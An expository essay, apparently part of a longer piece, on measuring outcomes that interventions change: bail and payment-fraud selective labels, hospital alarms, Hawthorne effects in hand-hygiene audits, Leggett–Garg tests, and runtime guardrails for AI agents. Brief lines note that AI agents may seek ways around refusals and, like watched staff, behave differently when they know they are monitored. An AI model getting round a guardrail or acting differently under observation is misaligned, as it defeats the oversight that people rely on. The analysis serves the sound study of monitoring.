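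*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier methods of this family as largely heuristic. It treats the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. It then works out when the observed data determine a model's error rate, which random assignment alone doesn't guarantee.

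The best-known figures on bail come from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of New York City. In its simulations, an algorithm that chose whom to jail could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The study had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records, so a hidden trait like the one above could bias the figures. Comparing judges of different leniency is a useful check because it relies less on such estimates.

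### Releasing blocked payments at random

A payment company can randomly allow some of the payments it would normally block, so it doesn't have to rely on lenient judges as bail studies do.

In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained why the online payment processor Stripe came to do this. A model gave every payment a fraud score, and Stripe blocked those that scored above 50. A year later, engineers retrained the model with the same algorithm and features and as much data as before, and it did much worse, first in validation and then in production. The new model had no outcomes to learn from for the payments that the old one had blocked. Manapat accepts that fraudsters adapt, a common explanation for such a drop, but thinks this doesn't explain one so large.

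Suppose a filter flags 1,000 payments. The company releases 50 of them at random and waits a couple of months for cardholders to dispute the fraudulent ones. If 30 of the 50 prove fraudulent, the best estimate is that 60% of the flagged payments, or about 600, were fraudulent. The standard error of that share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 0.069, so a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) runs from roughly 460 to 740 fraudulent payments. Without the release, the company would know only that the number was between 0 and 1,000. Releasing 200 payments would roughly halve the width of the interval, but the company would bear the losses from about 120 fraudulent payments instead of 30.

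Inverse-probability weighting gives the same estimate and also works when release rates differ. Each released payment counts 1/p times, where p is the probability that the company would let it through. Here p is 0.05, so each of the 30 frauds counts 20 times, which gives an estimate of 30 × 20 = 600. The estimate is right on average because each fraudulent payment adds 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is p × 1/p = 1. This works only if p is above zero for every payment.

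Manapat uses the weights to estimate recall, the share of all fraud that a filter catches. In his invented example, 900,000 payments out of a million score below 50 and go through, and 10,000 of them are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through and gives each a weight of 20. Of the 5,000, 4,000 are fraudulent, which represents about 80,000 frauds among the payments that score above 50. The filter therefore catches about 80,000 frauds out of 90,000, or 89%. (Real fraud is far rarer, on the order of 1 payment in 1,000 according to Stripe's *How we built it*.) Engineers use the same weights to train the next model, so that each released payment stands in for similar payments that the filter stopped.

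Releasing every flagged payment at the same rate wastes money, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent while one that scores 51 may well be legitimate. Manapat's better version lowers the release probability as the score rises. If the risk team allows $10,000 a month in losses from deliberately released payments, most of it then goes on payments that could plausibly be either fraudulent or legitimate. For each payment, the system logs the score, the release probability, the action the model would have taken and the action the system took. Engineers can use that log to test other rules, such as a threshold of 62, without running a separate trial for each.

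Very low release probabilities also make estimates unstable. When Stripe first tracked the filter's accuracy over a rolling 90-day window, the figures fluctuated because a payment released at a rate of 1 in 10,000 counts 10,000 times. One such payment entering or leaving the window could shift the whole estimate.

The calculation also requires the cases to be independent, and card payments often aren't. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. Manapat therefore treats the whole checkout session as one case and releases or blocks all of it. Otherwise, the sample would include second attempts made only because the filter blocked the first. This problem is more serious with AI agents, which can look for a way around a refusal.

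Manapat describes the aim as learning what payments would look like "in the absence of any blocking at all". Random release falls short of that, because fraudsters still know that Stripe blocks most flagged payments. If Stripe stopped blocking, fraudsters would presumably send more payments, and a 5% release doesn't show how many more.

### Alarms that change the outcome they predict

Hospital alarms are hard to check even though every patient has an outcome, because the better an alarm works, the less those outcomes resemble what it predicted. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) conclude in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more a model and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

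A hypothetical hospital first runs a deterioration alarm on 1,000 patients without showing anyone the alerts. The alarm flags 100 patients, 60 of whom deteriorate, and misses 20 others who do. The hospital then switches the alerts on for 1,000 similar patients, and nurses respond to each alert with a treatment that prevents two out of three deteriorations. The table includes the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates patients who deteriorate from those who do not. It is the chance that a random patient from the first group had a higher score than a random patient from the second, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

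| | Alerts hidden | Alerts on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of deteriorations flagged | 75% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Total deteriorations | 80 | 40 |

The alarm has become worse by every measure of accuracy, but half as many patients deteriorate. A hospital that judged the alarm only by its accuracy might withdraw it.

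The opposite case is more dangerous because it looks like success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the people it would have helped.

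Suppose that when everyone received radiotherapy, 70 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 50 of 100 with fast ones survived six months. Suppose also that radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, but that without it only 30 of the patients with fast tumours would survive that long. Under the new policy, deaths rise from 80 to 100. The model's accuracy, measured by AUC, also rises, from 0.60 to 0.70, because acting on the prediction that patients with fast tumours would do badly caused more of them to die, which widened the gap between the two groups.

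van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both, and their simulations include harmful models whose AUC rises by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects. High accuracy on historical data offers no protection, since harm depends on how treatment changes and whom the treatment would have helped.

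In their simplified setting, a change in AUC can still show whether a model helped or harmed patients, provided we know how they were treated before. Only one group's treatment changes, so a wider gap between the groups means either that the group with the good outlook improved or that the other got worse. In the radiotherapy example, everyone was treated before and the group with the poor outlook lost treatment, so a rising AUC is a sign of harm. In the alarm example, nobody was treated before and the high-risk group gained treatment, so a falling AUC is a sign of benefit. The proof assumes a single yes-or-no feature, an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. Few hospitals meet those conditions, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this reasoning only for checking afterwards whether a model used without proper evaluation did harm.

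A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 60% risk, 60% have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on the historical data and then leads to different treatment for different patients, it stays calibrated only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. Stable calibration, which a hospital might take as a sign that its alarm is working well, is therefore a sign that the alarm makes no difference to outcomes. Yet they say that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency on monitoring medical AI after deployment focuses on predictive performance.

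An alarm that appears inaccurate may in fact be inaccurate. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the Epic sepsis model, which many US hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge, and 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Also excluding scores from after clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids or certain tests lowered the AUC to 0.47, no better than chance.

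The problem is that the model's inputs include orders for antibiotics and tests, which show that a clinician already suspects sepsis. In 85% of the cases, these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. A model that uses them can score well by repeating what the clinician already suspects. Part of the drop came from having less data early in a stay, since the score of a comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but the Epic model's score fell further.

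The hospital was sending out alerts during the study, so the alarm could still have affected these figures. Only 5% of the alerts from before treatment were for patients who went on to meet the sepsis criteria, and Kamran and colleagues count the rest as false alarms. If prompt antibiotics kept some of those patients from ever meeting the criteria, some of the alerts they count as false were correct. Kamran and colleagues expect the live alerts to have mattered little, because an earlier study that left out stays eligible for alerts found similar accuracy. That seems reasonable, and accounting for prevented cases seems unlikely to turn an AUC of 0.47 into a good one.

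An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published on the model's positive effect on patients. Such results wouldn't contradict the Michigan figures, which measure accuracy rather than benefit. But an alarm that mostly follows clinicians' orders can do little to improve on them.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

It would be a mistake to retrain the deterioration alarm in the table on recent data, which is the usual response when a model's accuracy drops. In the second set of 1,000 patients, 20% of those the alarm flagged deteriorated, so the retrained model would estimate the risk for such patients at 20%. If the alarm sounds at 30%, it would stay silent for them, nurses would stop giving the treatment, and 60 of the 100 would deteriorate, as before. The 20% estimate would be correct for patients whom nurses treat, but a nurse deciding whether to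 treat needs to know the risk without treatment.

Retraining can also entrench a self-fulfilling prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives the patient a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with a chance below 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. The death goes into the records as a correct prediction. When engineers retrain the model, it learns from the records of transplant patients who were systematically denied ECMO, and it predicts an even lower chance of survival for the next such patient.

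Lenert and colleagues suggest modelling the treatment together with the outcome, so that the model estimates risk with and without treatment. This is the right thing to estimate, but it requires data on similar patients who weren't treated. If nurses treat every flagged patient, the hospital's own recent records won't include any such patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test of a model to be a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers have access to it and compare outcomes for the two groups of patients. This measures the benefit to patients directly rather than inferring it from the model's accuracy. If the model also runs silently for the caregivers without access, researchers can see what happens to patients it would have flagged when no alert reaches anyone. Those records are the valuable ones for retraining. Comparing outcomes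 before and after a hospital adopts the model is easier, but other policies may have changed in the same period.

### Cases that nobody may let through

All of these methods require that someone has let similar cases through. Stripe can afford to let some fraudulent payments through, and a hospital can run a trial while doctors are unsure whether an alarm helps. But no court would release a random sample of defendants it expected to kill someone, and no hospital would withhold antibiotics from patients in septic shock to test its alarm. For such cases the release probability p is zero, so the weight 1/p is undefined. Randomly releasing milder cases, however many, doesn't show what would happen in these.

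The remaining option is to extrapolate. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* starts with a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who is assigned cases effectively at random and releases nearly everyone. The misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. Real judges are stricter, so the researchers estimate that overall rate from how misconduct varies with release rates across real judges.

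Suppose that judges who release 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct in 12%, 14%, 16% and 18% of those they release. Extending the straight line through these points gives a rate of 20% for a judge who releases everyone. This assumes that 38% of the last tenth of defendants, whom even the most lenient judge jails, would commit misconduct. If none of them would, the overall rate is 16.2%, and if all of them would, it is 26.2%. The four observed points are equally consistent with all three rates. There is some reason to expect the line to bend upwards above 90%, because the last tenth are the people every judge found most alarming, though the straight line may still be a sensible guess.

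*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* offers another way to fill the gap, which is to learn from decisions on which the experts consistently agree. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, the model can treat such defendants as high-risk even though none of them has a recorded outcome. That is often reasonable, since agreement among people who decide separately is some evidence that they are right. But judges with the same training may share a mistaken belief about some kind of defendant. They would then agree just as consistently, and because they would release none of those defendants, there would be no outcomes to reveal the mistake.

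## Hand-washing audits and quantum measurements

An auditor who stands in a hospital corridor and counts how often staff clean their hands doesn't block or treat anybody, so no outcomes go missing the way they do when a judge jails a defendant. The count can still mislead, because staff who notice the auditor tend to clean their hands more often. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, a change in people's behaviour that comes from knowing they are being watched or studied. Physicists have a similar-sounding problem, because measuring a very small system can change what it does next. They can't find out how it behaves unmeasured simply by looking. Both problems call for comparing watched and unwatched cases, although the causes are quite different.

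### Counting with and without an auditor

For eight months, an electronic system in two units of a Toronto hospital recorded every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers and tracked where the hospital's auditors were. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) report in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* that staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour. The same dispensers were used 1.07 times an hour in the previous week, and dispensers out of sight during the audits were used 1.48 times an hour. The rise came after the auditors appeared, as the rate was only 1.50 in the five minutes before they arrived. This counts against the explanation that auditors chose busy periods. Dispenser use inside patients' rooms did not change significantly.

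Dispenser counts don't show how often staff fail to clean their hands when they should. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, measured this at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. They compared observations by 38 overt observers, mostly nurses, with those by 93 covert observers, mostly medical students on hospital placements. Both groups had nearly the same training and passed the same tests, and the students memorised short codes for what they saw until they could write them down unnoticed. The researchers then matched 3,047 overt observations one to one with covert observations from the same kind of department, occupation, location and time of day. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the occasions that called for it when observed overtly and 55% when observed covertly.

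The gap was much larger for nurses than for physicians, enough to reverse their ranking. Nurses complied 84% of the time under overt observation and 54% under covert observation, while physicians complied 68% and 57% of the time. The hospital had recruited the students through a campaign it started after finding that doctors had the lowest compliance of all its staff. If the covert figures are right, that finding may have reflected how strongly nurses react to an audit.

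Some of the gap may have other causes. The students received $0.30 for each occasion they reported, which gave them a reason to watch at busy times, when compliance tends to be lower. Students and nurses may also have judged the same behavior differently, despite the training.

Running two instruments at once is one way to separate a difference between them from a difference in behaviour. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a study of an intensive care unit in São Paulo, had people and sensors record the same period. The people recorded 64.7% compliance and the sensors 70.6%. With no human observer present, the sensors recorded 40.3%. The sensors were not stricter than the people, so the difference between instruments can't explain the drop. But the sensors also ran around the clock, so part of the drop may come from times of day when nobody audited.

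The effect seems to fade quickly. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues found that an auditor on two transplant wards raised hand-cleaning events in the nearest room about 2.5-fold, from 3.98 to 9.86 an hour, but the increase lasted no more than an hour after the auditor left. In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) found an immediate return to the earlier level in a German intensive care unit. Staff there already knew what to do, and did it when someone was recording them. The observer's identity may also matter, since a student recorded 70% compliance in the same unit where a well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded 80 to 85% over the years.

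Rahe and colleagues also try to correct the student's 70% compliance figure for the effect of being watched. They reduce it by 24%, to about 53%. However, they report averages of 3.9 events per patient per hour with the observer and 2.6 on days without one. That is a fall of a third, which would put compliance at about 47%. Both corrections assume that patients needed the same amount of care on both sets of days.

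Compliance isn't always higher when staff are openly observed. Zand, Sanaei and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence*, recorded 58.4% compliance under overt observation in nine Iranian intensive care units and 60.3% under covert observation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that intensive care staff are used to observers, or that some staff noticed the covert ones. Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, reviewed nine studies and found effects from 4.2% to 65.3%, with a median of 35.6%. They judged the studies' methods poor overall but thought the evidence for an effect on general wards was clear. Because the effects vary so widely, a hospital can't use another study's estimate to correct its own figures.

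### What happened at the Hawthorne factory

The effect is named after experiments at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled telephone relays and wound coils of wire. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the workers were responding to the attention.

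Researchers long believed that the lighting data had been destroyed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the data in two archives and concluded that the famous pattern was "entirely fictional". The engineers made every lighting change on a Sunday, when the factory was closed, so each new arrangement began on a Monday. Output rose sharply from Saturday to Monday, and by just as much when the lighting had not changed, because Saturday output was always very low.

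The longer-term figures are also less impressive than they first look. Output rose in the main experimental room during the second round of tests, but it also rose in the two rooms that had left the experiment. One of Levitt and List's statistical models puts output 3 to 4% higher while experiments were under way, but the difference disappears when they compare only days from the same room and month. They do find output responded slightly more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to daylight, and treat this as weak evidence for a subtler effect. They again find little support in daily data from part of the later experiments at the plant, in line with a 1992 reanalysis by S. R. G. Jones.

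The weakness of the original evidence is a reason not to treat the Hawthorne effect as a law, but it doesn't count against the hospital studies, which have their own comparisons. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, examined 19 studies designed to look for such effects, 12 of which found at least some evidence of one. The studies differed so much in what they did to participants that the reviewers doubted there was a single Hawthorne effect. The usual explanation is that people try to conform to what they believe the researchers expect, but the reviewers note that the studies were not designed to test it.

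### Why a covert count is still observation

An auditor who only counts does not intervene, whether or not staff know about the count. If all else is equal, the difference between an overt and a covert count therefore measures the anticipation effect. In hospitals, that includes the effect of staff expecting consequences after an audit. Purssell and colleagues mention that poor results lead to reminders and, in some organisations, punishment.

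The difference is an average over many occasions. In 1,047 of Wu and colleagues' matched pairs, the person under overt observation cleaned their hands and the person under covert observation did not. In 327 pairs, the reverse happened. Each pair joins two separate occasions, usually with different people, so this does not mean that an auditor deterred 327 people from cleaning their hands.

A covert observer may still affect behavior, because a nurse who doesn't know that a medical student is keeping count may behave better in front of the student than alone. Wu and colleagues point out that overt counts are 12 to 69% higher than covert human counts, but 1.6 to 3.1 times as high as electronic ones. They take this as a hint that covert observation reduces the observer's effect on behavior without removing it. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different hospitals and the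 electronic systems don't all detect the same occasions.

Electronic counting may itself affect behavior if staff know about it. According to EHS Today's *Study* (2014), a trade-press report on the Toronto research, 60 health workers had volunteered to take part. The low rate in that study therefore comes from people who knew a system was recording them, though they may have stopped thinking about it. This doesn't undermine the comparison, since the system ran whether or not an auditor was there. But the figure of 1.07 uses an hour, recorded without an auditor, doesn't quite show how staff behave when nothing observes them.

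Covert counting also depends on staff not expecting it. Purssell and colleagues report that the World Health Organization advises against it, partly because staff who discover it may become mistrustful. Once staff know that any colleague might be counting, they have a reason to act as though someone always is, and the covert count will start to resemble an overt one. The *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation*, guidance on hand hygiene for American hospitals, reserves overt observation for correcting mistakes and checking technique, and advises hospitals not to use it to estimate routine compliance. This division seems sensible, because an auditor whose presence makes people wash their hands is useful even if the resulting figure is wrong.

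### The Leggett–Garg test

In 1985 the physicists Leggett and Garg proposed a test of whether an object has a definite state when nobody measures it. Quantum mechanics allows an object to be in a superposition, a combination of two states in which it is not definitely in either until it is measured. We don't expect this of everyday things. *Leggett-Garg Inequalities* (Emary, Lambert and Nori, 2013) lists three assumptions in the everyday view: that an object with two distinct states is always in one or the other, that it is possible in principle to find out which without affecting what the object does afterwards, and that a measurement can't change the result of an earlier one. Someone who holds this view of large objects is called a macrorealist.

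Label the two states +1 and −1, and choose three times. An experimenter prepares the object in the same way over and over, and in each run measures it at two of the three times. C12 is the average product of the readings at times 1 and 2. It equals 1 if the readings always agree, −1 if they always differ and 0 if they agree half the time. C23 and C13 are the same for the other pairs. The test adds them up as

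K = C12 + C23 − C13.

If the object always has a definite state, there are only four kinds of history to consider, depending on when the state changes.

| When the state changes | Product at times 1 and 2 | Product at times 2 and 3 | Product at times 1 and 3 | Contribution to K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between times 1 and 2 only | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between times 2 and 3 only | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
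| In both intervals | −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Each history contributes at most 1, so the average over any mixture of histories is also at most 1. This bound, K ≤ 1, is the Leggett–Garg inequality.

Quantum mechanics predicts that a two-state system can break it. With suitable timing, the readings differ in 25% of runs between times 1 and 2, and in 25% of runs between times 2 and 3. A macrorealist would conclude that the readings at times 1 and 3 can differ in at most 50% of runs, since they can differ only if the state changes at least once, but quantum mechanics predicts 75%. The correlations are then C12 = C23 = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and C13 = 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so K = 1.5, the highest value a two-state system can reach.

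The three percentages come from separate sets of runs, and nobody measures at time 2 in the runs that give C13. Wilde and Mizel (2010), in *Addressing the clumsiness loophole in a Leggett-Garg test of macrorealism*, point out that if the experimenter measured at all three times in every run, it would be arithmetically impossible for K to exceed 1. A violation therefore depends on a difference between runs with a measurement at time 2 and runs without one, which makes the test similar to the hospital comparison.

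A macrorealist can accept the difference and attribute it to the equipment. Perhaps the object was in a definite state all along, and the detector knocked it into the other state or changed something else that affected it later. Wilde and Mizel call this the clumsiness loophole. Ordinary disturbance can indeed produce the same numbers. Emary and colleagues cite a classical model with only four states that reproduces the quantum pattern of violations if measurements can disturb it.

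Getting the same answer from two measurements in quick succession shows that the first left the state itself unchanged, but it might still have altered a hidden property that influences what the object does next. Tests of Bell's inequality, which concern pairs of distant particles, face a similar objection, but physicists can guard against it by placing the two measurements so far apart that not even light could travel from one to the other in time to affect the result. They can't do this when both measurements are on one object.

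### Detectors that stay silent

Leggett and Garg's own reply was to use measurements in which the detector never touches the object. In the example from *Ideal negative measurements in quantum walks disprove theories based on classical trajectories* (2014), an atom must be in one of two places. The experimenter puts a detector at the first place only. If it doesn't fire, a macrorealist must conclude that the atom was in the second place and that nothing interacted with it. The experimenter keeps those runs and discards the ones in which the detector fired, then moves the detector to the second place and repeats the procedure to get the other half of the data.

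Without that second step, the discarding would bias the result, as it would in a log that held only the runs a monitor had let through.

Knee, Simmons and colleagues (2011), in *Violation of a Leggett-Garg inequality with ideal non-invasive measurements*, carried out the first test of this kind. They used phosphorus atoms in silicon, with the spin of each nucleus as the system and the spin of an electron as its detector. The electron was meant to flip only if the nucleus was in one state. In some atoms, however, the electron started in the wrong state, so an interaction could look like no interaction. Knee and colleagues allowed for the worst case, in which each of those atoms behaved in whatever way would raise K the most.

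In Knee and colleagues' first run, 15% of the electrons started out wrong and K was 1.031. The hostile critic could explain any value up to 1.30, including this one. After the researchers cut the share to 5.6%, K was 1.296, well above the critic's new limit of about 1.11. (They report 1 − K, so their figures are −0.031 and −0.296.) This is a good way to handle an imperfect method, because it tests whether the known imperfection is large enough to explain the result instead of requiring a perfect measurement. *Violation of a Leggett-Garg inequality using ideal negative measurements in neutron interferometry* (2023) reports a later experiment with neutrons that exceeded the bound by 18 standard deviations.

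Frankfurt thought that as long as Black stayed idle, everything happened as it would have without him. A macrorealist has to say the same about a detector that doesn't click. According to quantum mechanics, however, the detector ends the superposition even when it doesn't click, and so changes what happens later. The macrorealist can still say that the detector interacted with a hidden part of the system without firing, and Knee and colleagues admit that no Leggett–Garg test can rule this out.

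### Control experiments that limit the disturbance

Wilde and Mizel reply by measuring how much each measurement disturbs the system. In a control experiment, the experimenter makes three measurements, then repeats the series without the middle one. If the joint results of the first and last measurements are the same both times, the middle one is "adroit". If they differ slightly, the size of the difference gives its disturbance, ε. The main test then uses several measurements that have each passed this check, and its bound is looser by the sum of their disturbances. If four measurements each have an ε of 0.02, a macrorealist must accept that K should not exceed 1.08.

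For an ideal quantum system, every measurement passes its own check perfectly, because each check places it next to another measurement of the same property, and repeating a measurement changes nothing. When the experimenter combines the measurements in the main test, K can still reach about 1.19. That is well below 1.5, but the result is harder to dismiss, because a critic has to suppose that measurements that are harmless one at a time disturb the system when they occur together. Wilde and Mizel call this the collusion loophole and consider it unnatural, though they don't claim to have excluded it. *Leggett-Garg test of superconducting qubit addressing the clumsiness loophole* (2016) applied the same approach to a superconducting circuit, with a separate check for each operation.

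Physicists disagree about how much of the loophole is left. *Proposal for a clumsiness-free test of macroscopic realism* (2019) holds that a critic can always use it against a Leggett–Garg test, however contrived the explanation becomes. *Quantum-foundational implications of information erasure upon measurement* (2023) argues that it matters only for measurements that erase information, and that a violation is strong evidence against macrorealism. For the small systems tested so far, the contrived explanations needed to keep the everyday view seem hard to accept. That judgment does not extend to large objects, since Emary and colleagues say that any of the systems in the experiments they review could hardly be called macroscopic.

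### No-signalling in time

A simpler test needs measurements at only two times. *Condition for macroscopic realism beyond the Leggett-Garg inequalities* (Kofler and Brukner, 2012) defines no-signalling in time as the condition that a measurement does not change the statistics of a later one. To check it, the experimenter measures at the later time in every run, adds an earlier measurement in half of the runs, and compares the later results with and without it.

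They illustrate it with objects that pass through a pair of slits and land on a screen. With both slits open, quantum mechanics predicts bands where many objects land, separated by bands where few do. The experimenter then blocks the left slit with a detector, so only objects from the right slit reach the screen, and afterwards does the reverse. A macrorealist expects the two single-slit patterns, added in the right proportions, to match the pattern with both slits open. Quantum mechanics predicts that the bands are missing from the sum, even though no object that reached the screen had set off a detector.

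This condition is stricter than the Leggett–Garg inequality in one respect. Halliwell (2017), in *Comparing Conditions for Macrorealism*, argues that a system can satisfy the inequalities while showing moderate interference, the quantum effect behind the bands, whereas the full set of no-signalling conditions allows no interference. But a single comparison of final results can miss a disturbance. Kofler and Brukner give the example of a collection of systems in which half start at +1 and half at −1. The table shows how often the system in this example is at +1 at time 3, using the percentages from the earlier example.

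| Starting state | No measurement at time 2 | Measurement at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 25% | 62.5% |
| −1 | 75% | 37.5% |
| Both together | 50% | 50% |

The measurement changes the results a great deal in each group, but in opposite directions, so the overall figure stays at 50%. An experimenter who looked only at the last row would conclude that measuring at time 2 makes no difference. The correlations between times 1 and 3 reveal the change because they relate each run's final result to its starting one. Clemente and Kofler (2015), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for macroscopic realism from quantum mechanics*, prove that a suitable combination of no-signalling conditions does detect every violation of macrorealism.

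Equal averages can mislead in a hospital for the same arithmetical reason. Zand and colleagues found almost the same overall hand-washing compliance under overt and covert observation, but not in every subgroup. After touching a patient's surroundings, staff cleaned their hands on 22% of occasions in the overt count and 46.9% in the covert one. Before touching a patient, the figures were 44.3% and 41.5%. The ratio of overt to covert compliance ranged from 1.14 in the medical units to 0.79 in the surgical ones. Some of these differences may reflect who was sampled, because the researchers did not match the two sets of observations, and nurses made up 74% of the overt set and 49% of the covert one. Still, the similar totals are weak evidence that observation changed nothing.

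### Where the analogy fails

A nurse responds to what she believes about the observer. A dummy camera could make her wash her hands more often, and a hidden camera that records everything would have no effect on her as long as she didn't suspect it. An atom has no beliefs, so a working detector affects it even when hidden, while a detector that is switched off and doesn't interact with it changes nothing. An AI model that reads a notice about monitoring is closer to the nurse in this respect.

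Hospitals can reduce the Hawthorne effect by observing staff secretly, or by leaving a device in place until people forget about it. In the Toronto study, the electronic counter could measure the auditor's influence because staff presumably cared less about the counter. But a physicist can't add a less intrusive instrument to watch the atom, because according to quantum mechanics, anything that fully reveals the state at time 2 has the same effect as the original measurement.

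Levitt and List also contrast the Hawthorne effect with the disturbance caused by quantum measurement. The Hawthorne effect depends on economic and psychological circumstances, so it may be large in one workplace and absent in another, and researchers have to measure it each time. Physicists can calculate the size of the quantum disturbance in advance from how the system evolves and when it is measured.

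The two cases may also differ in whether there is an unobserved fact to record. When nobody is watching, a nurse either cleans her hands or doesn't, and the only difficulty is that no one has recorded which. If the usual reading of quantum mechanics is right, an atom that nobody measures at time 2 may have no definite state then, so there would be no fact to record. The Leggett–Garg test can't establish this by itself, because a violation could mean either that the state was not definite or that every measurement disturbs it. The second is true in Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, where every particle always has a position and even a silent detector alters the wave that guides the particle from then on.

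## Guardrails that block an AI agent's actions

An AI agent reads the result of each step, so a guardrail that blocks an action also affects what the agent does next. A guardrail can influence an agent through what the agent expects, as a hand-washing auditor influences staff, but it also intervenes directly, sometimes several times in one run.

A guardrail is an intervening monitor that checks an action after the agent proposes it and before it takes effect. Computer scientists developed a theory of such monitors around 2000, long before language models operated tools. The theory's central requirement is that a monitor leave acceptable runs unchanged. Because of this requirement, monitored runs give information about how a program would behave without the monitor, but only if the program doesn't react to the monitor.

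### Runtime enforcement

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The monitor for this rule needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where it permits every step, and moves to "file read" as soon as the program reads a file. In that state, it halts the program if the program tries to send a message and permits every other step.

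Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation can't be undone later in the run. He also noted that watching a program's steps doesn't provide enough information to predict its other possible executions, and some rules depend on those. For example, whether a program leaks a secret x through an output y depends partly on what y would have been in other executions. A single run can't show this, so no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly the rule against leaks. Designers instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, and accept that it will also stop some harmless messages.

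Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, extended the theory to monitors that can also drop single actions or insert new ones. Let σ be the sequence of actions that the program wants to execute, and M(σ) the sequence that the monitor lets out. Ligatti and colleagues require two things of a monitor:

- Soundness: M(σ) obeys the rule, whatever σ is.
- Transparency: if σ already obeys the rule, M(σ) has the same meaning as σ.

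Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that blocks every action is sound. Transparency rules out that monitor. The strictest version, which Ligatti and colleagues call precise enforcement, requires the monitor to pass on each action of an acceptable run before processing the next one.

When a run is acceptable, then, a transparent monitor's record matches what the program would have done alone, but transparency doesn't restrict how the monitor handles a run that breaks the rule. If σ is "read file, send message, close file", one sound monitor might drop the message and let the program close the file, while another might halt the program after the read. *Predictability of Enforcement* (2011) criticises the theory for this gap. It argues that designers also need to specify how a monitor fixes bad runs, and proposes predictability as a further requirement.

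A more serious limitation for AI agents is that the theory treats σ, the program's list of intended actions, as complete before the monitor does anything, so no edit can change what the program tries next. If this were true of agents, a guardrail's log would record everything the agent would have attempted without the guardrail, and only the consequences of the blocked actions would be missing.

Ligatti acknowledges this in later slides. In the edit-automata model, a program "can't care about results of executed actions", which excludes even a program that reads an input and prints it. The slides present a replacement in which every action returns a result and the monitor can change both actions and results. For example, when a program asks for a list of files, the monitor can pass on the request and then remove hidden files from the answer. The program's next request may depend on the shortened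 list. This model can be used to determine whether the monitor handled each request and result correctly, but not what the program would have requested after reading the full list.

### From a refusal to the next action

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested a guardrail for agents that operate a desktop computer. The agent proposes an action, such as a click. The guardrail, itself a language model, receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If the label is "allowed", the computer carries out the action. Otherwise, the guardrail blocks the action and sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes something else. The agent gets at most three proposals at each step, and the run ends if the guardrail rejects all three.

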